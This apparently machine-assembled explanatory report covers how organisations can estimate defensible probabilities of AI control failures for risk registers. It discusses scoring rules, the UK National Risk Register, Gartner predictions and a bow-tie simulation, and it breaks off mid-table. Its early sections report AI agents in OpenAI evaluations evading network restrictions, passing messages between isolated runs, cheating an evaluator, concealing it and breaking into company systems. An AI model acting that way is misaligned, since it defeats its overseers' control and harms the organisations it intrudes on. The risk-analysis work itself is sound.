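# Eliciting defensible probabilities of AI control failures for corporate and public risk registers

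## What a risk register asks for and what makes a probability defensible

A risk register is an organisation's list of the things that could go badly wrong for it. Each entry has a likelihood, an impact, an owner and a planned response. Companies keep registers for their boards, auditors and insurers, and governments keep them for ministers and emergency planners. The columns for scenario, likelihood and impact follow the description of risk that the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick gave in 1981, cited in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025).

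The likelihood entered in a risk register can determine whether a safeguard is worth its cost. Suppose a failure would cost a firm $10 million, and a monitoring tool would prevent it for $200,000 a year. At an annual likelihood of 1%, the expected loss is $100,000, less than the cost of the tool, but at 3% it is $300,000 and the tool is worth buying. Public bodies face the same calculation with larger sums, and regulators may compare the likelihood with a preset limit. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference of more than 100 AI specialists, describes risk assessments as the basis for ranking risks, deciding whether a risk has crossed a threshold that demands action, and deciding whether to develop or deploy a system.

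Organisations can estimate the probability of a warehouse fire or burst pipe mainly from the base rate, which is how often such events have happened in comparable cases. There is no long record of AI systems escaping their operators' control. Touzet and colleagues add that outside researchers often lack access to the models, and that developers themselves cannot fully explain how a model produces its behaviour. Capability test scores can't replace the missing record, because a capability is a source of risk and its presence doesn't establish how likely harm is. Many organisations therefore describe the likelihood in a word or pick a likelihood band, which is a range of probabilities that the register treats as one score. Both require judgment, and elicitation is a planned procedure for getting such judgments from experts.

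### Two events that share a name

Experts cannot put a probability on "loss of control" until someone defines the phrase, and published definitions differ a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of the science, defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either impossible or extremely costly. The report separates this from the unintended behaviour that present systems already show. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body of 40 experts, uses a wider definition, under which humans have lost control when they cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

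*The Missing Boundary* (2026), a technical paper on autonomous agents, sets a still lower threshold for loss of control but defines it very precisely. Control is lost if an agent takes an action outside the set its operator has authorised at that moment, the action changes something observable in the outside world, and no safeguard interrupts the change. This excludes cases where an agent only considers an unauthorised action or a safeguard blocks its attempt.

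*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control, and uses "strict" only for outcomes that are permanent and affect every country. A register needs only two terms. A control failure is an event in which an AI system acts outside what its operators authorised and they do not stop it in time. Loss of control is the extreme case, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

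The difference between these definitions now affects how a real incident is classified. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got round network restrictions, passed messages between runs that OpenAI had meant to isolate, cheated an evaluator and tried to conceal it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN panel's brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, notes that no human directed the individual steps. People did stop the activity. Under the definition in *The Missing Boundary*, the probability of at least one "loss of control" somewhere in 2026 is 100%, because one has already happened. Under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, none has happened, and the UN panel declined to estimate how likely a severe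 case is or how soon one could happen.

A firm's own AI control failure and society-wide loss of control need separate probabilities, and neither probability sets a limit on the other. A firm that gives its agents few permissions may face almost no chance of an expensive control failure, while society-wide loss of control could begin in somebody else's data centre. The two risks also have different owners. A chief information officer can revoke an agent's access to the payment system but has no influence over the world's frontier laboratories. According to a House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate, the research organisation RAND told the British government in 2025 that governments and developers should agree on a shared definition.

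A register entry can also avoid disputes about causes. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated the OpenAI incident mainly as a failure to align a model, when in their view it was a failure of corporate oversight. If the entry is defined by what the agent did, how long it went on and what losses it caused, the outcome will be judged the same way whichever side is right.

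### What experts offer at present

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly". Some experts find loss of control implausible, because they think AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. Others take seriously outcomes as bad as human extinction. The report attributes the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. The evidence behind those expectations also changes quickly. In February 2026 the report described the relevant abilities as rudimentary and mostly confined to laboratory settings, but the Hugging Face break-in happened within months.

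Paul Christiano's recent statements are an example of an individual expert's unprocessed view. Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI models on human feedback, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In Toronto in November 2026, he told an audience that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Neither he nor Field (2026), who reported the remark in *'Sock puppets'*, gave a probability, so a reader could take "high" to mean 10% or 80%.

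Christiano did go further that evening. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he found "high" hard to pin down but put the chance of AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run things on Earth as humans do now, and that nobody could stop them. A week later, speaking as a private citizen in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he said the danger was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". This statement gives only an order of magnitude, but the headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, presents it as a point estimate.

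Christiano was giving lectures and interviews, not filling in a risk register, so this is not a criticism of him. But a risk manager who copied "10%" into a register would omit the condition about the speed of development and hide most of the estimate's imprecision. The entry would also concern a world takeover, which the firm can do very little about.

### An entry that can turn out true or false

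If a company's register says "AI loss of control: likely", no future event could show the entry to be wrong. A usable replacement is "Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, an AI agent deployed by the firm takes an unauthorised action that staff do not stop within 24 hours and that costs over $10 million."

Each part of the sentence prevents a later argument. The dates set the horizon, the period to which the probability applies. "Deployed by the firm" excludes a supplier's agent that misbehaves on the supplier's own systems. The firm needs a written list of permissions to judge what is "unauthorised", and if it has no list, it will discover that gap before it consults any experts. The 24 hours run from the action because starting them at discovery would reward staff for not looking. The cost needs a rule on what counts (repairs, compensation, lost sales) and a date on which the counting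 stops.

The wording is deliberately narrow. It excludes a $9 million failure, or a $50 million failure that staff halt after 23 hours. A firm that worries about such cases should give them separate entries.

### Degrees of belief, and how to score them

A 2% probability of a failure in 2027 expresses a degree of belief rather than a frequency, because 2027 will happen only once. A person who holds that belief would regard $2 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the failure happens.

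These beliefs are personal, but evidence can still count against the person who holds them. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster has said 20% on fifty occasions, about ten of those events should have happened. A forecaster who gives the long-run average for every question will be well calibrated but of little use, so scoring rules also reward telling likely events from unlikely ones. Two scoring rules are standard, and in both a lower score is better. In their formulas, p is the stated probability and o is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

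Brier score = (p − o)²

Logarithmic score = −ln(p) if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it does not

Let one expert give the running example 1% and another 3%.

| Stated probability | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Logarithmic, no event | Logarithmic, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.010 | 4.61 |
| 3% | 0.0009 | 0.9409 | 0.030 | 3.51 |

Under both rules, experts get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. With the Brier score, if an expert believes the probability is q and states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The expert controls only the first term, which is zero when p = q.

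The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules treat rare events differently. If a rare event happens, an expert who gave it a probability of 0.01% gets a Brier score of 0.9998, hardly worse than the 0.9801 of an expert who said 1%. Their logarithmic scores are 9.21 and 4.61, and an expert who said zero would get an infinitely bad score. The logarithmic rule seems more informative for a register of catastrophes, where the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters a lot. Its drawback is that one overconfident answer can ruin an expert's long record.

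### Changing the horizon

Experts often answer over five or ten years while the register wants one. If the chance of the event is the same every year, and P is the probability over n years, the annual probability is

1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

A 10% probability over five years converts to 1 − 0.9^(0.2), or about 2.1% a year. Dividing by five gives 2.0%, which is close enough here, but the error grows as the probability rises. A 50% probability over three years converts to 20.6% a year, while division gives 16.7%.

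The constant rate is the weakest assumption. Suppose the firm deploys more agents every year and the failure rate doubles annually. The same 10% over five years then means about a 0.3% chance of failure in the first year and, if nothing has failed by then, 5.3% in the fifth. Uncertainty about the rate has the opposite effect, making later years less risky. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the firm's set-up has a serious flaw, that a flawed set-up has a 50% chance of failing within five years, and that a sound one never fails. The total is again 10%, but the probability falls from 2.6% in the first year to 1.6% in the fifth, because four years without a failure are evidence that the flaw isn't there.

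Christiano's figures illustrate the problem. At a constant rate, his coin-flip estimate implies 20.6% for the first year, but he told the Toronto audience that much of the risk lies further out. His 10% for the coming year can't be used to check the conversion, because only the coin flip assumed development at full speed. For full speed, he told Patel only that the probability was "significantly more than" 10%. These statements are compatible, but neither could have been derived from the other. Asking experts about the register's own period is safer than converting estimates made for a different one.

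### How many questions separate 1% from 3%

The monitoring tool was well worth its price if the probability of failure was 3% but not if it was 1%, so it matters which expert is right. Seeing whether a failure happens in 2027 will barely help settle this. If the year passes without one, the odds in favour of the 1% expert improve by about 2%. If a failure happens, the odds in favour of the 3% expert triple, which is still weak evidence.

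A long record does better, but it has to be very long. If a forecaster gives a 1% probability on each of 100 unrelated questions, about one of the events should happen if 1% is right, and about three if the true rate is 3%. That difference is small enough to be due to luck, since a true rate of 3% still leaves a 19% chance of seeing one event or none. With 250 questions, the expected counts are 2.5 and 7.5. If we then reject the forecaster's 1% whenever six or more events happen, we have about a 4% chance of rejecting it when it is correct, and about a 76% chance of rejecting it when the true rate is 3%. So even a moderately reliable verdict needs roughly 250 resolved questions, and more if the questions are related. Questions about AI usually are, since one advance in capability can affect many of them at once.

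No company will collect 250 resolved questions about its own AI control failures. An analyst can instead test experts on other matters, for instance with seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts don't know. This tests how well a person handles uncertainty in general, so it is only indirect evidence of how well that person judges rare AI failures.

### A test of defensibility

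One year's outcome can hardly prove a small probability right or wrong, so a register owner has to defend how they arrived at it. Touzet and colleagues ask for much the same when they recommend structured elicitation with calibration, explicit uncertainty, and revision as evaluations and incidents come in. A likelihood is defensible if an outsider can confirm six things about it.

1. The event has a definition, with dates and thresholds, under which two people looking at the same facts would agree on whether it happened.
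2. The reasons are on file, so that a reader can trace the number back to evidence and assumptions and see which of them carry the most weight.
3. The judges have taken a test. Seniority and fame do not count as one.
4. The analyst chose the rule for combining their answers before seeing the answers. Otherwise it is too easy to pick the rule that gives a convenient result.
5. The entry states how uncertain the number is, including how far the experts disagreed.
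6. There is a date for revision, and a list of events that would bring it forward, such as a new model, wider permissions for the agents or a serious incident at another firm.

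## The UK National Risk Register and its treatment of AI

The British government describes how it compiles the National Risk Register in enough detail for an outsider to check the method against those six conditions. The register is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document for ministries and local emergency planners. The *National Risk Register 2025* covers 89 risks, and the *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July 2026, covers 95.

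### How a hazard gets its scores

Each risk belongs to a ministry, normally the one that deals with the subject day to day. The ministry writes a scenario and estimates its likelihood and impact. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), panels of technical and scientific experts, each with an independent chair, then review the work.

The scenario must be a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst plausible version of the risk after assessors exclude highly unlikely variations. In internal guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials asked for a "challenging yet plausible" scenario supported by intelligence reports, data or historical precedent. They wanted every ministry to follow this rule so that the government would not compare one risk's best case with another's worst case.

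In the register, likelihood is the chance that a scenario happens at least once within a set period. For accidents and natural hazards, the period is five years, and assessors use data, modelling and expert analysis. For malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyber attacks, it is two years because those threats change faster, and assessors weigh the attackers' intent and capability and the targets' vulnerability.

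The government plots the likelihood of malicious risks over two years and of non-malicious risks over five years on the same chart. This is a flaw because the positions can't be compared directly. At a constant rate, a 4% chance over two years is a 9.7% chance over five, so a cyber attack can appear one likelihood column to the left of an accident that is no more likely.

The register scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. The likelihood percentages are the same in the 2025 and 2026 editions, and the wording and impact figures below come from the 2025 edition.

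| Score | Likelihood | Term used by UK intelligence analysts | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | remote chance | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | remote chance | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | remote chance | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | highly unlikely | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | from "unlikely" to "almost certain" | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

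Assessors score seven kinds of harm and combine the results into one impact score. These harms include deaths, financial losses, and damage to essential services, security, the environment and international relations.

The register's likelihood percentages are much clearer than the words used to describe them. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives a pandemic a likelihood of 5–25% and labels that range "High". The intelligence term for the same range is "highly unlikely", which Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* uses for a new entry on cyber attacks against data centres. Both labels are defensible, since 10% is high for a national catastrophe and low for most other things. But a company that copied only the label into its own register could misjudge the likelihood by a factor of ten.

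The expert reviewers add information, point out uncertainties and help to resolve inconsistencies in the impact scores. The published method includes no test of their accuracy and no rule for combining their answers when they disagree about a likelihood. The lack of testing matters more for AI control failures than for floods, where long records can correct the reviewers' judgments. The method is stronger on uncertainty and revision. Each score has a confidence rating, the risk summaries show a range around each point, and the government now reassesses risks continually instead of waiting for the next edition.

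### What a worst case does to the probability

A hazard can happen at many levels of severity, so its probability depends on which level the scenario describes. A more severe scenario always has a lower probability than a milder one that includes it.

In an invented example, there is a 24% chance over five years of a flood that costs £300 million, a 5.5% chance of one that costs £3 billion and a 0.5% chance of one that costs £20 billion. For simplicity, at most one of these floods can happen. The ministry could describe this risk in three ways.

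| Scenario chosen | Chance of a flood at least this bad | Likelihood score | Impact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| £300 million | 30% | 5 | 3 |
| £3 billion | 6% | 4 | 4 |
| £20 billion | 0.5% | 2 | 5 |

All three rows correctly describe the same river. The expected loss is £337 million, of which the £20 billion flood contributes only £100 million. An entry for the worst flood alone would leave out 70% of the expected loss. Such an entry may be fine for deciding how many rescue boats to buy, but not for setting an insurance premium or deciding how much to spend on flood defences.

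The table also depends on the words "at least this bad". Without them, an assessor might try to estimate the chance of a flood that matches the scenario exactly. The river-flood scenario in the 2026 guide lasts two weeks, hits a large urban area and cuts off essential services for several weeks. A flood with exactly those features will almost certainly never happen, though a worse one might.

The rule is also partly circular, because assessors need a rough probability to discard "highly unlikely" variations before they estimate how likely the scenario is. For floods they can get one from river records, but experts disagree about whether the extreme outcomes of AI are highly unlikely. An assessor who finds human extinction by AI implausible will remove it and write a scenario about a disrupted hospital network, while a more worried assessor will keep it. They will then give probabilities for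 different events.

A single scenario can also direct attention to the wrong version of a risk. Before 2023, the register's pandemic scenario assumed an illness like influenza, but the pandemic that occurred was Covid-19. The government has since begun to use several scenarios for some risks, and the Cabinet Office reports that pandemic planning now covers all five routes of transmission.

### How a matrix can rank risks the wrong way round

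The register plots the scores on a grid, with likelihood along the bottom and impact up the side. Many companies use the same kind of chart, usually with red, amber and green cells. Risk analysts have criticised these charts for years. The best-known criticism is Tony Cox's 2008 paper, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* The basic problem is easy to reproduce with the register's bands.

Suppose a failure at a payments company has a 4% chance of happening and would cost £900 million, while a failure at a port has a 6% chance and would cost £150 million. Both risks have an impact score of 3 because both costs are in the hundreds of millions. The payments failure gets a likelihood score of 3 and the port failure gets a 4, so the matrix puts the port failure in the more serious cell, even though its expected loss is £9 million and the payments failure's is £36 million.

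Changing how the cells are coloured cannot remove the problem. Cox proved that a matrix can meet the modest requirement that every risk in a red cell be larger than every risk in a green cell only if no red cell shares an edge with a green one. Expected loss varies along a shared edge, so a risk just inside the red cell at the low end would be smaller than one just inside the green cell at the high end. Cox also estimated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. He found that a matrix can do worse than chance when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Many real registers have this pattern, and worst-case scenarios strengthen it.

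Companies often make things worse by multiplying the likelihood and impact scores. The British scales are roughly logarithmic, with each step in likelihood or deaths about five times the one before. Scores on such scales should be added, because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the quantities. For example, a 0.1% chance of 5,000 deaths means five expected deaths, while a 2% chance of 100 deaths means two. Multiplying the scores gives 1 × 5 = 5 for the first risk and 3 × 3 = 9 for the second, so the smaller risk ranks higher. This mistake ranks rare catastrophes too low, and most people would put loss of control in that category. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel showed in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, a later study of the oil and gas industry, that rankings can even change depending on whether 1 is the best score or the worst.

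Averaging scores has a similar effect. The British government groups some sensitive risks on the matrix and plots the average of their scores. If a group contains one risk with a probability of 0.5% (score 2) and another with a probability of 15% (score 4), the average score is 3, which corresponds to a probability of 1–5%. But if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 15%.

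Defenders of risk matrices usually reply that a matrix is meant for communication, not calculation, and this defence has some merit. The UK government presents its matrix as an aid to visualisation and comparison, and a minister can take in a page of 89 risks much faster than a table of probability distributions. A matrix also forces ministries to use a common scale. A risk in the top right corner is larger than one in the bottom left, and that is precise enough to show that a pandemic deserves more attention than a blocked port.

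The reply does not help with decisions near a boundary or inside a band. The monitoring tool in the earlier example is worth buying if the annual probability of failure is above 2%. If the firm used the British bands for its one-year entry, 1.5% and 4% would both score 3, so the score would not help it decide whether to buy the tool. The obvious remedy is to keep the estimated probability and its range in the register and use the matrix only to display them. The British risk summaries partly do this by showing the uncertainty around each point.

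### AI as a chronic risk

The government distinguishes acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which are long-term problems that wear down the economy, security or way of life. The register scores only acute risks. In the 2025 edition, the government classes AI as chronic, together with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. It gives misinformation and lost economic competitiveness as examples of harm from AI. Loss of control over AI is not among the register's 89 risks.

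The UK government covers chronic risks in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025. It includes the use and capability of AI among its 26 risks. It assigns no probabilities, on the grounds that such risks are too systemic and enduring for the usual method to suit them. Officials instead reviewed the literature, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks might affect one another. This approach is reasonable for studying how AI might change the labour market over twenty years, but it does not produce a likelihood estimate that a risk manager could enter in a register.

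In February 2026 an MP asked the Cabinet Office whether the next edition would include loss-of-control scenarios. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister responsible neither promised an entry nor ruled one out (Jarvis, 2026). He pointed to the chronic-risk documents and said that the science ministry's separate AI Risk Register does include loss-of-control scenarios, but he gave no likelihood for them. The science ministry received a related question about how the government coordinates its preparations for loss of control. In a reply also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) described a fund of up to £27 million for alignment research and research at the AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, but named no coordinating mechanism.

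The July 2026 edition has seven new risks. The guide lists cyber attacks on water infrastructure, a "digital resilience failure" such as the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, two risks to data infrastructure, interference in democracy, disruption of the criminal justice system and accidental damage to the gas network. The list in Defence Online (2026) includes a cyber attack on police systems, which the guide does not name. Loss of control is on neither list, and the guide still gives AI as an example of a chronic risk, so loss of control apparently has no scored entry. Ministers must now show how chronic risks, including AI, affect the acute ones, so AI does come in indirectly. The guide notes that AI can make cyber attacks faster and easier to launch, but that example involves people using AI as a weapon, which is a different problem from a control failure.

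International comparisons are of little help here. The World Economic Forum's 2026 report on global risks discusses the long-term effects of AI on jobs, societies and military applications, but its rankings come from a survey of how respondents perceive broad risks, which cannot be converted into the probability of a defined event.

### Whether loss of control should have a score

The government's treatment of climate change is a good argument for giving AI a scored entry. The government classes climate change as a chronic risk but scores heatwaves and floods separately as acute risks. It could handle AI the same way, with slow effects on work and trust in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* and a sudden incident involving AI agents in the main register.

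The government is already preparing for such an incident. In the summer of 2026, several AI agents acted beyond their operators' intentions, including in one case at the AI Security Institute. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, then told Parliament that £115 million would go to two programmes, one of which will build a national capability to respond to incidents with AI agents. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned that a major incident of this kind could unfold faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle. An event that needs its own emergency response seems to be an acute risk.

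An entry would also require one ministry to own the risk, write a scenario and defend its estimate before a panel. Companies might notice the entry too. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), from the BCI, a professional body for business continuity, reports that just over 40% of organisations use national or industry registers when they look for new threats.

The main argument against an entry is that the evidence is thin. The summer's incidents are limited precedents because they all arose in testing or development, in some cases with safeguards deliberately reduced. Narayan said that existing good practice and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented them, but also that the organisations affected had all met the cyber security standards in their jurisdictions. Neither statement gives a rate for ordinary commercial use. However, the register already scores a nuclear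 miscalculation between other countries, which also has no useful base rate, so a lack of data has not prevented an entry before.

Officials could also object that an entry would duplicate others, because the register is meant to prepare the country for consequences, such as a loss of water or power, whatever caused them. If an AI agent shut down a water company's systems, hospitals would need the same tankers as after an ordinary cyber attack, but the objection applies much less to stopping the incident. Responders would have to find every running copy of the agent and revoke its access, possibly with help from a foreign developer, and a plan for burst pipes doesn't include those steps.

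The government would also have to choose a time horizon. An AI agent that breaks into a network while pursuing a harmless task behaves like an attacker, but no human intended the attack. If the government classed the incident as an accident, it would assess the probability over five years, and a probability of 10% would score 4. If it used the two-year horizon for malicious risks, the same constant rate would give a probability of 4.1%, which would score 3.

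These objections are manageable for a limited incident, but much less so for a full loss of control. The impact scale stops at 1,000 deaths and tens of billions of pounds, so a global catastrophe would get the same score as a bad flood. Nobody would be left in a position to carry out most of the emergency plans. Expert views would also span the entire likelihood scale, from sceptics who would choose the lowest band to Christiano, whose estimate of about 50% for development at full speed falls in the highest. A single point on the matrix would show almost nothing about that disagreement.

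The better candidate is therefore something like "Within two years, AI agents acting outside their operators' authorisation disrupt an essential service for at least 100,000 people in the UK for more than 48 hours." Experts could estimate its probability, a ministry could plan for it, and everyone could later agree on whether it had happened. The extreme case could stay in the science ministry's register, preferably with a published range of expert estimates.

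The entry should include more than a likelihood. In its response to the 2023 edition, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, asked the government to also assess vulnerability, including how well existing safeguards work, what response plans exist and how fast a risk develops. Officials can inspect safeguards and response plans directly, even while the probability remains a matter of judgment. The Cabinet Office is also considering how organisations could identify and report near misses with AI. If it collected those reports along with the number of agents in use, assessors could begin to estimate a base rate.

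## A Gartner prediction and a 12.8% estimate: how scenario probabilities go wrong

A risk manager who finds no scored entry for loss of control in the national register will soon find numbers and deadlines elsewhere. In 2026, Gartner gave a date by which AI would cause an infrastructure failure, and a simulation study put the probability of losing control of AI at 12.8%. Neither is ready to copy into a register, although both appear to be.

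### What Gartner predicted

In February 2026 Gartner, an IT research and advisory firm, predicted that a misconfigured AI system "will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country" by 2028. The press release, *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026), defines "cyber physical systems" (systems such as power grids and robots, in which computers sense and control physical things) but none of the terms needed to judge whether the prediction came true.

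The word "misconfigured" in the Gartner prediction is ambiguous. Gartner analyst Wam Voster mentions a flawed update script and a misplaced decimal, so a human mistake in the settings clearly counts. It is less clear whether the word covers a model that has correct settings but learned from bad data, or an AI agent that changes the settings itself. A grid controller that obeys a mistyped limit is doing what its operators told it to do, so the prediction could come true without a control failure in the sense used here.

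The term "AI" is also hard to define. Gartner's example is a predictive model that mistakes ordinary electricity demand for instability and cuts off whole regions. Grid engineers were forecasting demand with statistics long before anyone called it AI, so someone would have to decide whether a thirty-year-old regression model counts. "Shut down" has no minimum duration or number of people affected, so a forty-minute stoppage at one waterworks might be enough. "A G20 country" is ambiguous too, because the G20 includes the European Union and the African Union as well as 19 countries. It is unclear whether Greece, which is in the EU but is not itself a G20 member, would count.

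The phrase "by 2028" could mean before 2028 starts or before it ends. Gartner's own usage doesn't settle which, because a 2022 slide deck from the firm uses both "By 2025" and "By YE25" (year-end 2025). The first reading allows 687 days from the date of the press release, and the second allows 1,053. At a constant rate, an event with a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2028 would have a 36% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

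The prediction also covers 19 countries. If the probability that it comes true in at least one of them is 50%, and the countries are equally exposed and independent, the probability for any one country is only 3.6%. If each country has twenty comparable infrastructure operators, the probability for each operator is about 0.2%. A water company that copied the headline into its register as "likely" would overstate its own risk more than a hundredfold.

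### The November outages as a test

In November 2026 the United States, a G20 country, had a run of large technology failures. According to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), Microsoft's email and office tools failed on 11 November, and a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours on the 13th. A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on the 16th. On the 17th, Apple's services went down after an internal update, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal network for classified communications.

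The US government counts both transport and banking as critical infrastructure, so part of Gartner's prediction was arguably met. It is much harder to argue that the "misconfigured AI" part was met. The government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix and said AI was not the cause.

AI's role in a failure can be indirect, as it was in the NSA case. AI had helped to find security flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Organisations hurried to install the patches, and some systems then failed to restart. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said this had happened at the NSA. As Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe it, the flaws were real and the trouble came from patching them.

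A strict judge would say that none of these outages fulfils the prediction, and that seems the better reading. A more generous judge could point to the NSA, or wait for an investigation to find a machine-learning component somewhere in the aviation network. They would be disagreeing about the prediction's wording, so more evidence about the outages would not settle it.

A version that people could judge true or false might read: "Between 1 March 2026 and 31 December 2028, an error in the settings of a machine-learning system interrupts electricity, water or air travel for at least one million people for at least four hours in one of the 19 G20 member countries, according to an official investigation published by the end of 2029." This version would miss any case that the operator kept secret.

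### Probabilities and track records

Gartner has put probabilities on some predictions. Gartner (2005) gave a 0.7 probability that at least 75% of IT organisations would change their role by 2011. Graham and Feinberg (2006), in *Gartner Study on DBMS Identifies Spending and Deployment Trends*, gave 0.7 to the prediction that MySQL, a free database program, would be "a serious choice for mission-critical applications" by 2008. Giving a probability was better than writing "will", but it is of little use if nobody can say what counts as a serious choice. Gartner's *Predicts 2011*, a research note from December 2010, and the press release of February 2026 contain no probabilities.

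Gartner does not appear to publish a full score for its predictions. *Predicts 2011* describes a practice of reviewing one earlier prediction that was on target and one that missed. A firm that is right 90% of the time and a firm that is right 10% of the time could both produce one of each. Gartner's *Corrections 2026* (2026) covers documents that the firm withdrew or updated, not whether its predictions came true.

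Individual predictions suggest that Gartner's record is mixed. Gartner (2021) predicted that by 2026 games built on non-fungible tokens, a kind of digital collectible, would lift a company into the world's ten most valuable. No company had got there that way by the end of 2025. Gartner (2020) predicted that by 2025 customers would pay freelance experts to resolve 75% of their customer service needs. That seems wildly wrong, but it is hard to think of anyone who measures it. The firm can write better questions. Gartner (2014) predicted that mobile digital assistants would carry out more than $2 billion of online shopping on their own by the end of 2016, and added a "near-term flag", a milestone that readers could check a year earlier.

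More recently, Gartner (2025) gave a threshold, predicting that "death by AI" legal claims would exceed 2,000 by the end of 2026 because of insufficient safeguards. With less than a month to go, anyone checking the prediction would still have to decide whether a lawyer's letter counts as a claim, which countries to include and how to establish that poor safeguards were the reason. A medical software company that wanted to use the prediction in its risk register would need the rate of claims per product or per patient, which a worldwide total doesn't provide.

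Other analyst firms do more to grade themselves. Forrester's *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* checks a prediction that fewer than 20% of enterprises would bet on a particular growth strategy against a survey in which 13% of respondents chose it. Forrester's *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2024?* is less rigorous in places. Forrester conceded that it couldn't say definitively whether generative AI was shaping new products, and it relied partly on impressions from conversations with clients, which are a weak test of its own predictions but better than none.

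Nucleus Research's *Tech Predictions Accuracy Challenge* puts that firm's success rate at 94.2% and challenges Gartner to report its own. But anyone can reach 94% by predicting things that were going to happen anyway, and without stated probabilities, readers can't calculate a Brier score or compare the firm with a simple guess. An old Computerworld check of analysts' forecasts is more relevant to AI. The leading firms did very well on established subjects such as mainframes and storage. They did less well in new fields without clear baselines and badly on rare events with huge effects, and AI control failures fall into both of these categories.

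### The defence of a provocative scenario

Gartner could fairly reply that this criticism misses the purpose of its predictions. In *100 Data & Analytics Predictions Through 2026*, the analyst Duncan (2022) told clients that the point of such a prediction "is not to be right!" but to provoke thought. He also warned them to treat longer-term predictions as less likely to come true. Gartner (2016) called that year's list "a provocative look at what might happen".

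This argument has some merit. The February press release recommends an override that only authorised operators can use, a realistic simulation of the plant for testing changes, and constant monitoring with a way to undo those changes. An operator that can't override its AI should add a way to do so whether the probability of a shutdown is 2% or 20%. Even the word "will" may be useful in a planning exercise, because Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found in 1989 that people came up with more reasons for an event when they had to treat it as certain.

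The defence fails when the remedy is expensive. Like the monitoring tool in the earlier example, a full-scale simulation of a power network is worth buying only if a failure is likely enough, and the operator can't learn that from a provocation. Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. In a 1978 study by John Carroll, people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 presidential election rated a Carter victory as more likely than did people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. A team that has rehearsed an AI blackout should probably not enter its likelihood in the risk register the same day.

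Gartner also knows that some clients use its predictions for other purposes. Duncan's slides include a poll asking how the audience uses them, and one option is as "quotable quotes" that make a business case more credible. The press sometimes tones the predictions down. Digital Terminal's headline, *Gartner Predicts Misconfigured AI Could Shut Down Critical Infrastructure*, replaces "will" with "could", which makes the claim more defensible and even harder to prove wrong.

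### How a simulation arrived at 12.8%

A preprint posted in June 2026 has the opposite problem. It puts the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. The preprint uses a bow-tie diagram, a standard tool in industrial safety. The undesired event (the "top event") is in the middle. The threats that could cause it are on the left, each followed by barriers that might stop it, and the consequences are on the right, behind their own barriers.

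The preprint calculates the probability of the top event by multiplying the chance of each threat by the chance that every barrier on its path fails, then adding the results. It includes a full table of inputs, so anyone can repeat the calculation. The version below uses the most likely value for each input.

| Threat | Chance of threat | Chance that all its barriers fail | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
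| AI rapidly improves itself | 15% | 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 10.8% | 1.6% |
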